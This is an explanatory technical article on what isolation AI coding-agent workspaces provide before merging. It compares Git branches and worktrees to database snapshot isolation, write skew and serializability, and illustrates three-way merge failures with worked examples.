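# What isolation guarantees AI agent workspaces actually provide before changes merge back

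## Agent workspaces, merging and two meanings of isolation

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands. A developer describes a task in ordinary words, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent works on the code until it has a set of changes to propose. Many developers now run several agents on the same project at once. Each agent gets its own workspace, where it alone edits and runs code, so that the agents do not overwrite each other's files. When an agent finishes, a person or a program merges its changes into the shared code.

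Toolmakers and researchers usually describe these workspaces as isolated, which is reasonably accurate while the agents are working. It is harder to say what separation before the merge guarantees about the result afterward. Database researchers were studying a closely related question decades before coding agents existed, and they also call their subject isolation, though they use the word in a different sense.

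### From starting commit to merge

Most coding agents work with Git, a program that keeps the history of a project's files. Each commit in that history is a stored snapshot of the whole project. Git stores states rather than changes, according to its glossary, so it has to compare two commits to find the changes to merge. A branch is a line of development, represented by a name that points to the latest commit and moves forward with each new one. Teams usually call the shared branch "main".

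An agent's run begins at one commit. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts a new workspace from the newest commit on the project's main branch that the developer's machine has on record. According to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*, if the machine has not fetched the shared code in the last 24 hours, Claude Code fetches it, waits at most five seconds, and uses the stored copy if the fetch fails. An agent can therefore start from a copy fetched almost 24 hours earlier, even when everything works as designed.

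The workspace is commonly a worktree, a container or a virtual machine. A worktree is a second working directory attached to the same Git repository, with its own files and its own branch. According to Git's manual, it shares everything else with that repository except a few files specific to the directory, such as the record of which branch is in use. A container isolates more, giving a program its own virtualized view of the operating system. However, *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that the container still uses the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. A single flaw in the kernel is therefore enough for a program to escape, which is why *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends stronger barriers for agents that execute generated code.

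A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. Google's agent Jules uses a fresh one for every task. According to Google's *FAQ*, Jules copies the repository into the machine, installs the other software the project needs, and makes its changes. The machine is separate from the developer's computer but not fully isolated, because it has internet access.

Inside the workspace, the agent edits, runs tests and revises. GitHub, which hosts Git repositories, offers its own agent, and *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a typical arrangement. Each session runs in a short-lived environment for at most 59 minutes. The agent works on one branch at a time and can open only one pull request per task.

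A pull request is a proposal to merge the changes on one branch into another. On its web page, reviewers can discuss the proposal and read the diff, the list of lines that the branch adds and removes. The page also shows the results of continuous integration tests, which a server runs automatically when someone submits new commits. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, once those tests pass, the changes are ready for a colleague to review or for merging.

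Both the diff and the test results depend on the state of the shared code, which can change. When it can, GitHub prepares a simulated merge of the branch with the shared code so that automated checks can examine the result before anyone merges the branch. But GitHub's *Pull requests* warns that two GitHub pages can show different diffs for the same pair of branches, usually because the shared branch has changed since the pull request opened.

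It changes because other agents are going through the same steps. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) presents a system where this happens all the time. A manager agent first commits any preparatory work to main so that all the "engineer" agents start from the same state, then assigns tasks based on dependencies between parts of the code. Each engineer edits in its own worktree, runs the tests that directly involve the files it modified, and commits. The manager then tries to merge that commit into main. If the merge conflicts, the engineer pulls the latest main into its worktree, resolves the conflict there and resubmits.

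If two engineer agents start together and the manager merges the first one's work before the second finishes, the second's tests will have passed against an outdated version of main. Geng and Neubig prescribe sending the second engineer back to the latest code only if the merge conflicts. Otherwise, the next safeguard is any later tests or final review.

### How Git combines two changes

Git's standard method is the three-way merge. Suppose that a settings file has three lines when two agents start work:

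```
attempts: 3
log: off
timeout: 10
```

Agent A changes the first line to `attempts: 5`. Agent B, in its own workspace, changes the third to `timeout: 20`. To combine the edits, Git looks for the merge base, which its manual defines as the best common ancestor of the two commits. Here, that is the commit both agents started from. Git compares each agent's version with the merge base and keeps both edits, because only A changed the first line and only B changed the third. This is a clean merge, meaning one that finishes without reporting a conflict. If both agents had changed the first line to different values, Git would have reported a textual conflict and left both versions in the file for someone to choose between.

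Suppose the program must also never keep a customer waiting for more than 60 seconds in total, a rule that appears nowhere in the file. The original settings allow 3 attempts of 10 seconds, or 30 seconds in total. A's version allows 50 seconds and B's allows 60, so each agent's tests pass. The merged file allows 5 attempts of 20 seconds, or 100 seconds in total.

Git is working as designed here, since it only compares lines. Programmers call this a semantic conflict, where two changes merge cleanly and work alone but fail together. Database researchers call this particular pattern write skew, and they have studied it far more closely than most Git users have.

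### Transactions and snapshots

Many programs can read and write the same database records at once, so databases group work into transactions. PostgreSQL's *Transactions* describes a transaction as several steps bundled into a single all-or-nothing operation. Other transactions cannot see the intermediate states. The purpose of the bundling is to take the database from one consistent state to another, as *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) explains. For example, halfway through a transfer between two accounts, the money has left one account but not reached the other, so no other transaction should calculate totals then.

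In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, each concurrent transaction sees a snapshot of the data as it stood at one moment (Lane, 2000, *Transaction Processing in PostgreSQL*). An agent that starts from a commit is in much the same position, because its files stay the same when other agents merge their changes.

"Commit" means different things in databases and version control. When a database transaction commits, its changes take effect for everyone. An agent's commits affect only its own branch until that branch is merged into main, so the merge corresponds to a database commit. The agent's whole run therefore resembles a transaction, with the starting commit as its snapshot.

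At that moment a database applies a rule about what other transactions have done in the meantime, which can force a transaction to fail and start again. The strictest common standard, serializability, requires the same outcome as running the transactions one after another in some order. The merged settings file does not meet this standard. If B had started after A finished, it would have found 5 attempts already in the file, and its tests would have rejected a timeout of 20 seconds. The reverse order would have stopped A in the same way.

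### Containment and transaction isolation

People use "isolation" to mean two different properties. Containment limits what an agent can reach or damage, such as the files it can open, the networks it can contact and the passwords it can read. It is useful even when there is only one agent. Transaction isolation governs how concurrent pieces of work may affect one another's reads, writes and combined result. It matters only when other agents or people are editing at the same time.

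Some papers use only one of the two meanings. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, always uses "execution isolation" to mean containment. Five of the agents it covers run in Docker, a popular container system, and rely on the container's boundary as their main safety mechanism, because commands inside it never touch the host's files directly. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) uses the database meaning and argues that agents need more isolation than databases supply. Traditional transactions mainly guard against conflicting access to the same data, but the work of two agents can also clash because the meaning of one part depends on another.

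*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build software around language models, uses both meanings of isolation without distinguishing them. It first describes a sandbox as limiting what an agent can read, write and modify. A few lines later, it describes cloud sandboxes with separate copies of the files as ensuring that one execution "cannot contaminate another". That is true of the executions, but their outputs still have to be merged.

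*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a group of agents for mathematical research. Each agent can read selected results from earlier stages but can write only to its own directory, from which the paper concludes that concurrent agents "never interfere". This is true of the files on disk. But two agents could start from the same earlier result and define the same term in incompatible ways, and with separate directories the conflict would go unnoticed until a third agent tried to use both definitions.

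Descriptions of worktrees are even looser. Geng and Neubig call a worktree "a fully isolated workspace", although it shares a repository with every other worktree. *git worktrees*, a guide from the JavaScript package manager pnpm, says an agent has "full isolation" to edit, test and install without affecting other agents. But the guide also describes a setup script that links one settings folder, with a single list of approved commands, into every worktree, so a developer who approves a command for one agent approves it for all of them.

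Anthropic makes a narrower claim, that worktrees "isolate file edits". In one of the two versions of its guide, the company promises that edits in one session "never touch files in another". In the other, it promises each session "a separate copy of the files to edit", which is easier to defend.

A workspace can have either property without the other. For example, an agent might work in a virtual machine with no network connection, a stricter arrangement than Google's. On Monday the machine receives a copy of an online shop's code, in which a function called `charge` expects an amount in dollars. On Tuesday another agent changes `charge` to expect cents, updates every call to it in the shared code, and merges. On Wednesday the first agent delivers a new file containing a checkout page that calls `charge` with an amount in dollars. Git merges the file cleanly because no lines overlap, and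 the new page charges 40 cents to a customer who owes 40 dollars.

The virtual machine fully contained its agent, so the agent could not have harmed anything outside the machine. The sealed copy also gave the agent a stable view of the code from start to finish, which is part of what a database provides. But nothing checked at the end whether the code the agent had read was still current. If the two agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the second would have started from code that included the first one's changes.

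In the opposite case, both agents share one ordinary directory on a developer's laptop, with no container or virtual machine, but follow a strict locking rule. Before reading a file, an agent must take a read lock, which several agents may hold at once. Before writing, it must take a write lock, which excludes all other agents. It keeps every lock until its task is done. Berenson and colleagues state the classical theorem behind this rule, which is that the result is serializable if every transaction locks whatever it reads or writes and takes no new lock after releasing one.

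The locks have to cover searches as well as single files. An agent that searches for every caller of `charge` has, in effect, also read that there are no others, so its lock must prevent anyone from adding a new caller until the agent finishes. Such locks would prevent the dollars-and-cents accident, because one agent would have to wait for the other. They would not prevent either agent from emailing the developer's passwords to a stranger. An agent could also take a write lock on every file in the project and delete them all, and the deletions would still be serializable.

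Locks of that strength would leave agents waiting on each other for much of the day, which defeats the purpose of running them in parallel. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant of the same name that gives each task its own branch and worktree. If the folder is not a Git repository or has no commits yet, the assistant edits the user's files directly. A lock on the repository makes merges happen one at a time so that they cannot interfere with each other. Because the lock does not cover the earlier reading and editing, a task waiting to merge can still deliver work based on code that the previous merge has just replaced.

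## What database theory says about branching and merging

Locks prevent conflicts between agents by making them wait. A database can instead let transactions run at the same time, each on its own view of the data, and check for conflicts when one tries to commit. Both this approach and giving agents separate workspaces to merge later assume that most pieces of work will not conflict. How safe that assumption is depends on what the database compares at commit, or what Git compares at merge.

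### Lost updates and snapshots

Database researchers describe concurrent work with short histories. In the notation that Berenson and colleagues use, r1[x] means that transaction 1 reads item x, w1[x] that it writes x, c1 that it commits, and a1 that it aborts, so that the database throws its changes away. One of their histories runs:

```
r1[x=100]  r2[x=100]  w2[x=120]  c2  w1[x=130]  c1
```

A lost update occurs when one transaction overwrites another's committed change. For example, two transactions both read a balance of 100. Transaction 2 adds 20 and commits. Transaction 1 then adds 30 to the 100 it read earlier and writes 130, when the balance should be 150.

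Snapshot isolation, which the same paper defines, prevents it with two rules. Each transaction reads the data that others had committed when it started, plus anything it has written itself. When it tries to commit, it fails if another transaction has committed in the meantime and wrote any of the same items. Berenson and colleagues call this "first-committer-wins". Fekete, Liarokapis and colleagues (2005), in *Making Snapshot Isolation Serializable*, show the rule working on a balance of 50:

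```
r1[x=50]  r2[x=50]  w2[x=70]  c2  w1[x=60]  a1
```

Transaction 1 aborts because transaction 2 got there first. It can start again, read 70 and write 80.

*A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) points out that the snapshot alone stops a transaction from seeing uncommitted data, or data that changes while it runs, regardless of what the database checks at commit. An agent in its own worktree therefore keeps a stable view even if its changes are later merged carelessly.

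### Write skew

Fekete and colleagues give the standard example of what snapshot isolation misses. A married couple has two bank accounts, one holding 70 and the other 80. The bank lets either account go negative as long as the sum stays positive. Both partners withdraw 100 at the same time, from different accounts:

```
r1[x=70]  r2[x=70]  r1[y=80]  r2[y=80]  w1[x=-30]  c1  w2[y=-20]  c2
```

Each transaction read a combined balance of 150, which was enough to cover its withdrawal of 100. Together, the two withdrawals leave the couple at minus 50. First-committer-wins allows both because the transactions wrote to different accounts.

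This is write skew. *TOKI* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, reports tests for it on PostgreSQL 17.10. At the repeatable read level, PostgreSQL's version of snapshot isolation, the database blocked every lost update but allowed write skew every time. Only the serializable level prevented it, by aborting one of the two writers.

Researchers test whether a history is serializable by drawing a graph with an arrow from one transaction to another whenever the first must come earlier in any one-at-a-time order. An arrow runs from T1 to T2 if T2 read something T1 wrote, if T2 overwrote something T1 wrote, or if T1 read a version of an item that T2 later replaced. The last case is a read-write dependency, and T1 must come first because it saw the old value. If the arrows form a loop, no order can satisfy them all. The couple's withdrawals form the smallest possible loop, since each transaction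 read the account that the other then changed.

Fekete and colleagues proved that whenever snapshot isolation produces a non-serializable history, the graph contains a loop with two read-write dependencies in a row, each joining two concurrent transactions. This is because only read-write dependencies can join concurrent transactions. A snapshot shows only what others committed before it was taken, and first-committer-wins stops two concurrent transactions from both writing the same item. Every non-serializable history under snapshot isolation therefore involves an item that one transaction read and another then changed.

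Sometimes a conflict involves a record that did not exist when a transaction searched for it. In another of their examples, a company limits each employee to eight hours of assigned work a day. Two transactions each search for an employee's assignments on a certain day, find none, and add one of five hours. The employee now has ten hours of work, although neither transaction changed a record that the other had read. To detect this conflict, the database has to count the search itself as a read, as with the search for callers of `charge`. Researchers call this a predicate read.

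The loop can also pass through a transaction that writes nothing. Suppose a checking account and a savings account both hold 0. A withdrawal of 10 starts and reads both balances. A deposit of 20 into savings then commits, and the customer prints out the balances, 0 and 20. The withdrawal then commits, still working from its old snapshot, and charges an overdraft fee of 1. The printout shows that the deposit came before the withdrawal, so there should have been no fee. Without the printout, the history would be serializable, because the withdrawal could have come first. Similarly, an audit of the main branch between two merges can be accurate and still describe a state of the code that fits no sensible order of the changes around it.

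### Checking what a transaction read

A database can close the gap by checking reads as well as writes. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, described how to do this without locks. A transaction goes through a read phase, a validation phase and, if validation succeeds, a write phase. In the read phase it may read anything but writes only to local copies, and the system records which items it reads (its read set) and writes (its write set). In the simplest version of validation, the system checks whether any transaction that committed after this one started wrote an item that this one read. If so, the system discards the local copies and restarts the transaction. Otherwise, the local copies replace the shared data. They called the method optimistic because it relies on the hope that conflicts will be rare.

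Brooker (2024), in *Snapshot Isolation vs Serializability*, reduces the difference between the two standards to one line. Write R for a transaction's read set and W for its write set, and suppose that transaction 1 has committed while transaction 2 was running. Transaction 2 may then commit only if:

```
snapshot isolation:   W2 ∩ W1 = ∅   (they wrote nothing in common)
serializability:      R2 ∩ W1 = ∅   (2 read nothing that 1 wrote)
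```

For the couple, W1 is {x}, W2 is {y} and R2 is {x, y}. Snapshot isolation allows both withdrawals because the two write sets do not overlap. Under the stricter rule, transaction 2 would have to restart because it read x, which transaction 1 wrote. It would then read x as -30 and y as 80, and the second withdrawal would be denied.

Under optimistic concurrency control, a transaction that fails validation must run again, and the amount of repeated work rises with the transaction's length. Kung and Robinson pointed out that a system can keep only so many old write sets. If a transaction runs for long enough, the system no longer has the records to validate it and must restart it. A transaction can also fail validation repeatedly. They proposed running such a transaction once more while no other transaction may commit, which they admit amounts to locking the whole database.

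*Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases* (Cahill, Röhm and Fekete, 2008) introduced a check with less overhead, called serializable snapshot isolation. It keeps ordinary snapshot isolation but adds a marker whenever a transaction reads an item. The marker doesn't block other transactions, but it lets the database detect when one transaction reads an item and a concurrent one writes it. If a transaction has one such dependency coming in and another going out, the database aborts one of the transactions involved. This rule relies on a theorem that every harmful loop of dependencies contains this pattern. The database doesn't check whether the dependencies form a loop, so it sometimes aborts harmless transactions. In a test where transactions seldom competed for the same data, the method added 10 to 15 percent overhead compared with plain snapshot isolation.

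The markers have to outlast the transaction that made them. Another transaction that is still running might overwrite an item after its reader has committed, and the database can detect this only if it still has a record of the read.

### A Git branch as a transaction

In *Git Workflow is Snapshot-Isolated*, Jaffray (2024) argues that programmers who use Git already work under snapshot isolation, mostly without knowing it. If the starting commit is the snapshot and the merge is the database commit, a textual conflict works like the first-committer-wins rule. It stops the second of two people who changed the same lines, but not someone whose work depended on lines that somebody else changed.

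*Generic Version Control*, a paper by Yilmaz and Dittrich for the 2025 CIDR database conference, reaches nearly the same conclusion from a longer comparison of Git with databases that keep several versions of their data. It describes Git's guarantees as "similar to snapshot isolation" and says that Git is prone to write skew because a merge checks writes only against other writes. The resemblance was already known before either paper. The blogger will62794 mentions a "folk understanding" of it in writing about TARDiS, a 2016 storage system that gives transactions Git-style branches.

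Jaffray's example has two programmers. Abby adds a third field to a data structure and updates every place in the code that creates one. Bill, on another branch, writes new code that creates the structure with the original two fields. Both branches pass their tests. Git merges them cleanly, and the result does not compile. Jaffray has heard this called "merge skew" and says that it is exactly the same thing as write skew. (The term is not settled. In *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (2026), it means that two branches of one AI workflow used incompatible versions of some resource, such as a policy.)

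Jaffray does not draw the graph, but his claim holds if Abby's search counts as a read. Bill read the old definition of the structure, which Abby changed, so Bill must come before Abby. Abby searched for every place that creates the structure, and Bill then added one, so Abby must also come before Bill, which makes the graph a cycle. The same is true of the agent that switched `charge` from dollars to cents and updated every call it could find.

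If Abby had changed the definition without looking for the places that used it, there would be only one arrow. The merged code would then match what they would have produced if Bill had worked first and Abby second, but it would still be broken. Serializability guarantees only that concurrency adds no new errors. Kung and Robinson explicitly assume that each transaction, run alone on good data, leaves good data behind.

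### Two permission checks

The following example is invented, but every step in it is ordinary. A web application lets administrators delete projects, and it checks twice that the user is an administrator:

```
# web.py
def handle_delete(user, project):
    require_admin(user)
    delete_project(user, project)

# projects.py
def delete_project(user, project):
    require_admin(user)
    storage.delete(project)
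```

One test covers the rule. It sends a delete request from an ordinary user through the web page and expects a refusal.

Two agents start from this commit, each told to tidy up one part of the code. Agent A, working on the web pages, sees that `delete_project` does its own check, so it removes the check in `web.py` as redundant. Agent B, working on the project functions, sees that the only caller has already checked the user, so it removes the check in `projects.py`. Each agent is right about the code on its own branch, which still has one check and passes the test.

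The edits are in different files, so Git merges both branches cleanly:

```
# web.py
def handle_delete(user, project):
    delete_project(user, project)

# projects.py
def delete_project(user, project):
    storage.delete(project)
```

Now anyone who can reach the page can delete any project.

To write this as a history, let x stand for the check in `web.py` and y for the check in `projects.py`, with 1 for present and 0 for removed. The rule is that x + y must be at least 1. Committing here means merging into main:

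```
rA[x=1]  rA[y=1]  rB[x=1]  rB[y=1]  wA[x=0]  wB[y=0]  cA  cB
```

A read y as 1 and B replaced it, so A must come before B. B read x as 1 and A replaced it, so B must come before A:

```
A  -- read y, which B then changed -->  B
B  -- read x, which A then changed -->  A
```

If A had finished before B started, B would have found no check in `web.py` and kept its own, giving x = 0 and y = 1. The other order gives x = 1 and y = 0. The merged code has x = 0 and y = 0, which neither order can produce. Cahill and colleagues give a similar example in which two hospital doctors each go off duty because the other is on duty.

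The two write sets, {x} and {y}, do not overlap, so comparing them would not reveal a conflict. B's read set contains x, so Kung and Robinson's validation would have made B restart after A merged, and B would have found only one check left. A reviewer of A's diff can open `projects.py` on A's branch and confirm that the other check is there, and a reviewer of B's diff can do the same with `web.py` on B's branch. The test would expose the mistake only if someone reran it on the merged code.

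### Where the comparison breaks down

Fekete and colleagues say that their proofs work at any level of detail, so an item may be a table, a row or a single field. In practice a system has to choose a level, and that choice determines which conflicts it detects. Suppose the settings file with its `attempts` and `timeout` lines were instead one row in Aurora DSQL, a database from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Concurrency control in Aurora DSQL*, when two transactions modify the same row, the later one to commit fails. One agent would have had to start again, and there would have been no 100-second wait.

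If each file is treated as an item, Git doesn't provide even snapshot isolation, because it lets two concurrent transactions write the same item and combines the results. Dolt, a database built to behave like Git, works similarly. DoltHub's *Are Git Branches MVCC?* shows Dolt merging two changes to the same row because they were in different columns, where an ordinary snapshot database would abort one of the transactions. This avoids many needless retries when the columns are unrelated, but when a rule connects them, it allows write skew that a row-level check would have prevented.

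Treating each line as a data item brings Git closer to database theory, though a line is only a position in a text. Yilmaz and Dittrich explain that Git also reports a conflict when two branches change adjacent lines, assuming that neighboring changes probably affect each other. Changes to two unrelated settings can therefore conflict because they are on adjacent lines, and Git can cleanly merge changes to two halves of the same rule if they are at opposite ends of a file.

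Git also merges identical edits without reporting a conflict. Yilmaz and Dittrich give the example of a number that starts at 5. Two branches each add 1, so both change the line to 6, and a Git-style merge produces 6. The result should be 7, because both increments should count. Git allows this lost update even though both branches changed the same line, whereas snapshot isolation would have aborted one of the increments.

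When a transaction conflicts with another, a database discards its work, and the transaction can run again from the beginning with fresh reads. In a conflicting Git merge, a person or an agent resolves only the disputed lines and keeps the rest of the branch, including any part that depends on something that has since changed.

Agents can also update their snapshot partway through their work, which a transaction under snapshot isolation cannot do. If an agent pulls the latest main into its worktree, the files it opens afterward come from a later moment than the ones it has already read. The pull replaces the old files on disk, but the agent may still rely on what it read in them. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that whatever an agent reads stays unchanged in its context, the running text on which the model bases its next step, until the agent reads the item again or someone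 tells it about the change. The pull also moves the merge base forward, so when the agent merges, Git checks for conflicts only with changes made since the pull and not whether the agent's work depends on outdated files it read earlier.

Lyu and colleagues rate separate copies followed by a merge lower than Jaffray does. They compare this arrangement to read committed, a weaker isolation level at which a transaction sees only committed data, but its reads may reflect different moments and updates can be lost. The comparison seems too harsh for an agent that stays on its starting commit, since its files do not change and Git catches most competing edits to the same line. It is fair for an agent that pulls often.

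In their main example, two agents worked on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run software in containers. One agent searched for services running a faulty version and repaired three of them. The other looked up the version of one of those services before the repair and created a trial copy of it. Both reported success, but the cluster ended up with a trial copy of the faulty version. The first agent's search had missed the new copy, and the second agent's reading was out of date by the time anyone might have used it. This is write skew involving a search, and the label makes no difference here because snapshot isolation would have allowed it too.

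The largest difference is that Git does not record what anyone read. A commit stores the resulting files, but not the fact that agent A opened `projects.py` before editing `web.py`. A's diff omits `projects.py` because A never changed it. The repository therefore contains none of the read-write dependencies that Cahill and colleagues' method detects. A more careful merge tool could not recover them from the history, although it could guess at some by analyzing which parts of the code refer to each other.

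The programs that run the agents are better placed to keep such a record, because agents read files through tools that these programs provide. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) found that current programs for coordinating agents do not keep one. The paper proposes recording everything an agent observes through its tools and instructions, and treating its searches as predicate reads.

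### Why engineers settle for snapshot isolation

Databases can track what transactions read, but most users do without the protection this gives. *Aurora DSQL* (Brooker, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2026) explains why the database offers snapshot isolation and nothing stricter. Most programs read far more than they write, so a rule that aborts transactions based on their reads would abort many more of them than a rule based on writes. The paper also reports, from conversations with customers of Aurora, an older AWS database, that few choose the serializable level for their live applications. Brooker (2025) writes that many developers, if not most, have decided that write skew is not a problem for them.

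Optimistic read checking suits agents even less well, because they often search a whole repository before changing a few lines and lose minutes of work when they have to start over. Lyu and colleagues tried it on ten workloads where agents competed for the same data. It aborted 0.95 times per trial on average, ran slightly slower than letting the agents take turns, and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge.

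Even those figures may make the method look better than it is. An agent that runs the test suite has, in effect, read all the code that the tests execute, because its conclusion that the change is safe depends on all of it. If a merge tool counted all that code as read, it would send back nearly every branch whenever another branch merged. Rerunning the tests on the combined code usually takes less effort than redoing the work. Jaffray mentions that busy teams use a bot to do this, which takes pull requests in order and makes sure that they pass together. Such a bot would have caught the missing permission checks through the one test that covered them.

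For the most important rules, database engineers use narrower remedies that turn a dangerous read into a write, which the ordinary check can detect. In Aurora DSQL, a transaction can add `FOR UPDATE` to a read, and the database treats the rows as if the transaction had changed them. If the married couple's transactions both read the two accounts this way, one of them fails. Fekete and colleagues suggest storing the total of both accounts as a separate item and requiring every withdrawal to update it, so that two concurrent withdrawals always conflict.

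The second method carries over to Git. The web application could keep a file that records where each permission check is, along with a rule that anyone who removes a check must update its entry:

```
delete_project: admin check in web.py and projects.py
```

Agent A would change the ending to "in projects.py" and agent B would change it to "in web.py". Git would report a textual conflict, and whoever resolved it would see that both checks were about to be removed.

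The wording of that line matters more than it would in a database. Suppose it recorded only a number:

```
delete_project: 2 admin checks
```

Both agents would change the 2 to a 1. Because the edits are identical, Git would merge them without a conflict, and the file would then show one remaining check when none remained.

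## What a three-way merge checks, and which changes it can lose

Git lets both of those edits through because it decides each region of a file separately, by comparing three versions of it. Write O for the region's text in the merge base, and A and B for its text in the latest commit on each branch:

```
A = O and B = O      keep O
A ≠ O and B = O      take A
A = O and B ≠ O      take B
A = B, both ≠ O      take the new text once
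all three differ     report a conflict
```

According to Git's manual, a change that only one side made goes into the result "verbatim". This rule does not depend on what the text means or on either branch's history between the merge base and its latest commit.

### Matching the lines

Before a tool can apply the rule, it has to match the lines on each branch to lines of the merge base. The classic program for this is diff3, written in 1988. It compares the base with A and then with B, each time looking for the longest sequence of lines that appears in both in the same order. Base lines that match in both comparisons count as stable. Whatever lies between them is a region that at least one side changed.

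Khanna, Kunal and Pierce (2007), in *A Formal Investigation of Diff3*, give an example with six lines:

```
O    1 2 3 4 5 6
A    1 4 5 2 3 6
B    1 2 4 5 3 6
```

Both branches moved lines 4 and 5 up, A further than B. When diff3 compares each branch with the original, only lines 1, 2 and 6 match in both comparisons. Only A adds anything between lines 1 and 2, so diff3 accepts A's lines 4 and 5 there. All three versions differ between lines 2 and 6, so diff3 reports a conflict. If someone resolves the conflict by choosing B's text, the file reads 1 4 5 2 4 5 3 6. If lines 4 and 5 were a function, the file would define it twice.

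Diff3 can report a conflict between edits to well-separated parts of a file, though programmers generally assume it never will. Khanna and colleagues expected a long enough untouched stretch between the edits to prevent this, or else a stretch whose text appears nowhere else in the file, but neither is sufficient. For example, a file might repeat the lines 1 2 many times. Branch A adds another pair at the top, and branch B replaces the last pair with a 3. Because all the pairs look alike, diff3 can match the lines as if A had added its pair at the bottom, where B made its change. It then reports a conflict, however long the file is.

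Diff3 provably offers a narrower guarantee. If each branch edits only its own end of the file, and some line between the edits occurs exactly once in all three versions, the merge is clean and has only one possible result. A function's header can usually serve as that line. The guarantee does not extend to branches that each edit several places, even with unique lines between them. Diff3 also lacks other properties users might expect. For example, small differences in the input can lead to very different clean merges.

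The proof does not strictly cover Git, because it assumes the longest possible match, and Git's default line-matching method, histogram, does not always find one. Git's *Merge Strategies* notes that matches on unimportant lines, such as the closing braces of different functions, can cause bad merges. Even where the proof applies, it guarantees only that the merge is clean, not that the merged file is correct.

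### A revert that disappears

The same page of Git's manual describes a change that a clean merge loses. Say a setting is 1 when branches A and B start, and both change it to 2. Later, someone on branch B finds that 2 causes trouble and changes it back to 1.

```
                     merge base    branch A    branch B
what happened            1            2        2, then 1
what Git compares        1            2            1
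merged value                          2
```

Git compares only the merge base and the two latest commits. B's value matches the base, so Git treats the line as unchanged by B and takes A's 2. The merge drops B's revert without reporting a conflict, even though the revert was the last of the three edits and the only one anyone made after seeing the effect of the new value.

Snapshot isolation would not allow this, because both transactions wrote the item, even though one of them restored its old value. Git compares values and has no list of writes.

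The manual says that "some people find this behavior confusing". *docs* (brian m. carlson, 2020), a proposed addition to Git's documentation, explains it again because people ask about it so often. Rebasing avoids the problem because it replays a branch's commits one at a time on top of main, so the revert is applied as a separate change.

Microsoft's *Stop cherry-picking, start merging, Part 2* (2018) gives a realistic example. A team finds a problem with a new feature, so it switches the feature off in a configuration file on the feature's branch and copies that commit to main, which Git calls cherry-picking. Later the team fixes the feature on its branch and switches it back on. When the team merges the branch into main, the fix arrives but the feature stays off. If someone then merges main back into the branch, the feature goes off there too.

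The result depends on how often the team merges. If the team had merged the branch once while the feature was off and again after the repair, both merges would have been clean and the feature would have ended up turned on.

A merge can lose a change even when nobody deliberately reverts anything. In another of Microsoft's examples, a programmer adds a fifth item to a list and raises its declared length from 4 to 5, and another branch cherry-picks the change. The programmer then removes a different item and lowers the length to 4. After the merge, the list has four items but a declared length of 5. An agent that copies another agent's temporary fix and later undoes it in its own worktree would create the same conditions.

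### Keeping one side of a conflict

When Git does report a conflict, someone still has to combine the edits, and the quickest way is to keep one side. Here two agents have each added a country to an online shop's delivery list:

```
merge base    ship_to: [DE]
agent A       ship_to: [DE, FR]
agent B       ship_to: [DE, IT]
```

The correct result probably includes all three countries. If B's branch is already in main and whoever merges A's branch keeps A's line, Italy disappears, which is a lost update. Git stopped the merge, much as first-committer-wins would have, but the person or agent resolving the conflict discarded B's change.

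Git can also resolve conflicts automatically with the option `-X ours`, which keeps the current branch's text wherever the two sides conflict and merges everything else as usual. If agent B had added Italy in the conflicting text and Italian tax rates in another file, the merge would drop Italy but keep its tax rates. The similarly named strategy `-s ours` discards all of the other branch's changes but still records the branch as merged.

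That record makes the loss hard to undo. B's last commit becomes the merge base for the next merge between the two branches, so merging B's branch again does not bring Italy back. Merging main into B's branch removes Italy there too, because only main's version of the line differs from the merge base.

In *Integrating Noninterfering Versions of Programs*, Horwitz, Prins and Reps (1989) show that a forced merge can lose both edits and whole statements. They ran diff3 in a mode that produces a merged file even where the versions conflict. The base program had six statements. One variant swapped the first two, and the other swapped a later pair and reversed the order of the program's two halves. The merged program was identical to the second variant. When they gave diff3 the variants in the opposite order, the merged program was missing three of the six statements, including the one that computed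 one of the program's two results.

### Conflicts that merge cleanly

A textual conflict can be a false alarm. The programming blog Haacked describes a file in which Alice adds the line `using System.Text;` and Bob adds `using System.IO;` at the same spot. Git reports a conflict, though the program needs both lines.

In a semantic conflict, changes merge cleanly but don't work together. The easiest semantic conflicts to find are those that stop the merged program from compiling, which engineers call build conflicts. Haacked mentions a common one, where one developer renames a variable while another writes new code that uses the old name. Git merges the branches without reporting a conflict, but the result doesn't compile. In a language like Python, which doesn't check for this at compile time, the error may not appear until that line runs.

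Other semantic conflicts compile and then do the wrong thing. Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri (2018), in *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges*, imagine two developers who fix the same bug in different places, each by adding 1 to a variable:

```
merge base      A               B               merged
                x = x + 1                       x = x + 1
                                x = x + 1       x = x + 1
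return x        return x        return x        return x
```

Each fix is correct alone, but the merge tool kdiff3 combines them without a warning, and the merged program adds 1 twice. To find the mistake, someone has to read the merged code closely or run a test on it that checks this value. Sousa and colleagues mention that many people speculate that a bad merge caused Apple's "goto fail" bug, a duplicated line in its code for secure connections.

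Sometimes it is unclear whether two changes conflict. In another example from Haacked, Alice moves a `Teacher` field from the student record to the class record, while Bob moves it to the enrollment record. After the merge, the class and enrollment records both have the field. Git reported a conflict in the student record only because Alice had added a line where the field used to be. The merge tool gmaster, which parses C#, flagged the two moves as a probable semantic conflict. At the time, gmaster intervened only after Git had reported a conflict, so it would have missed this one without Alice's extra line.

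### Comparing what programs compute

Horwitz and colleagues applied the merge rule to the values a program computes. They compare the final value of every variable in a base program and two variants. If a variant's value differs from the base program's, the merged program must give the variant's value. If all three programs give the same value, the merged program must give that value too. The variants interfere if, from some starting state, the three programs give three different values for the same variable.

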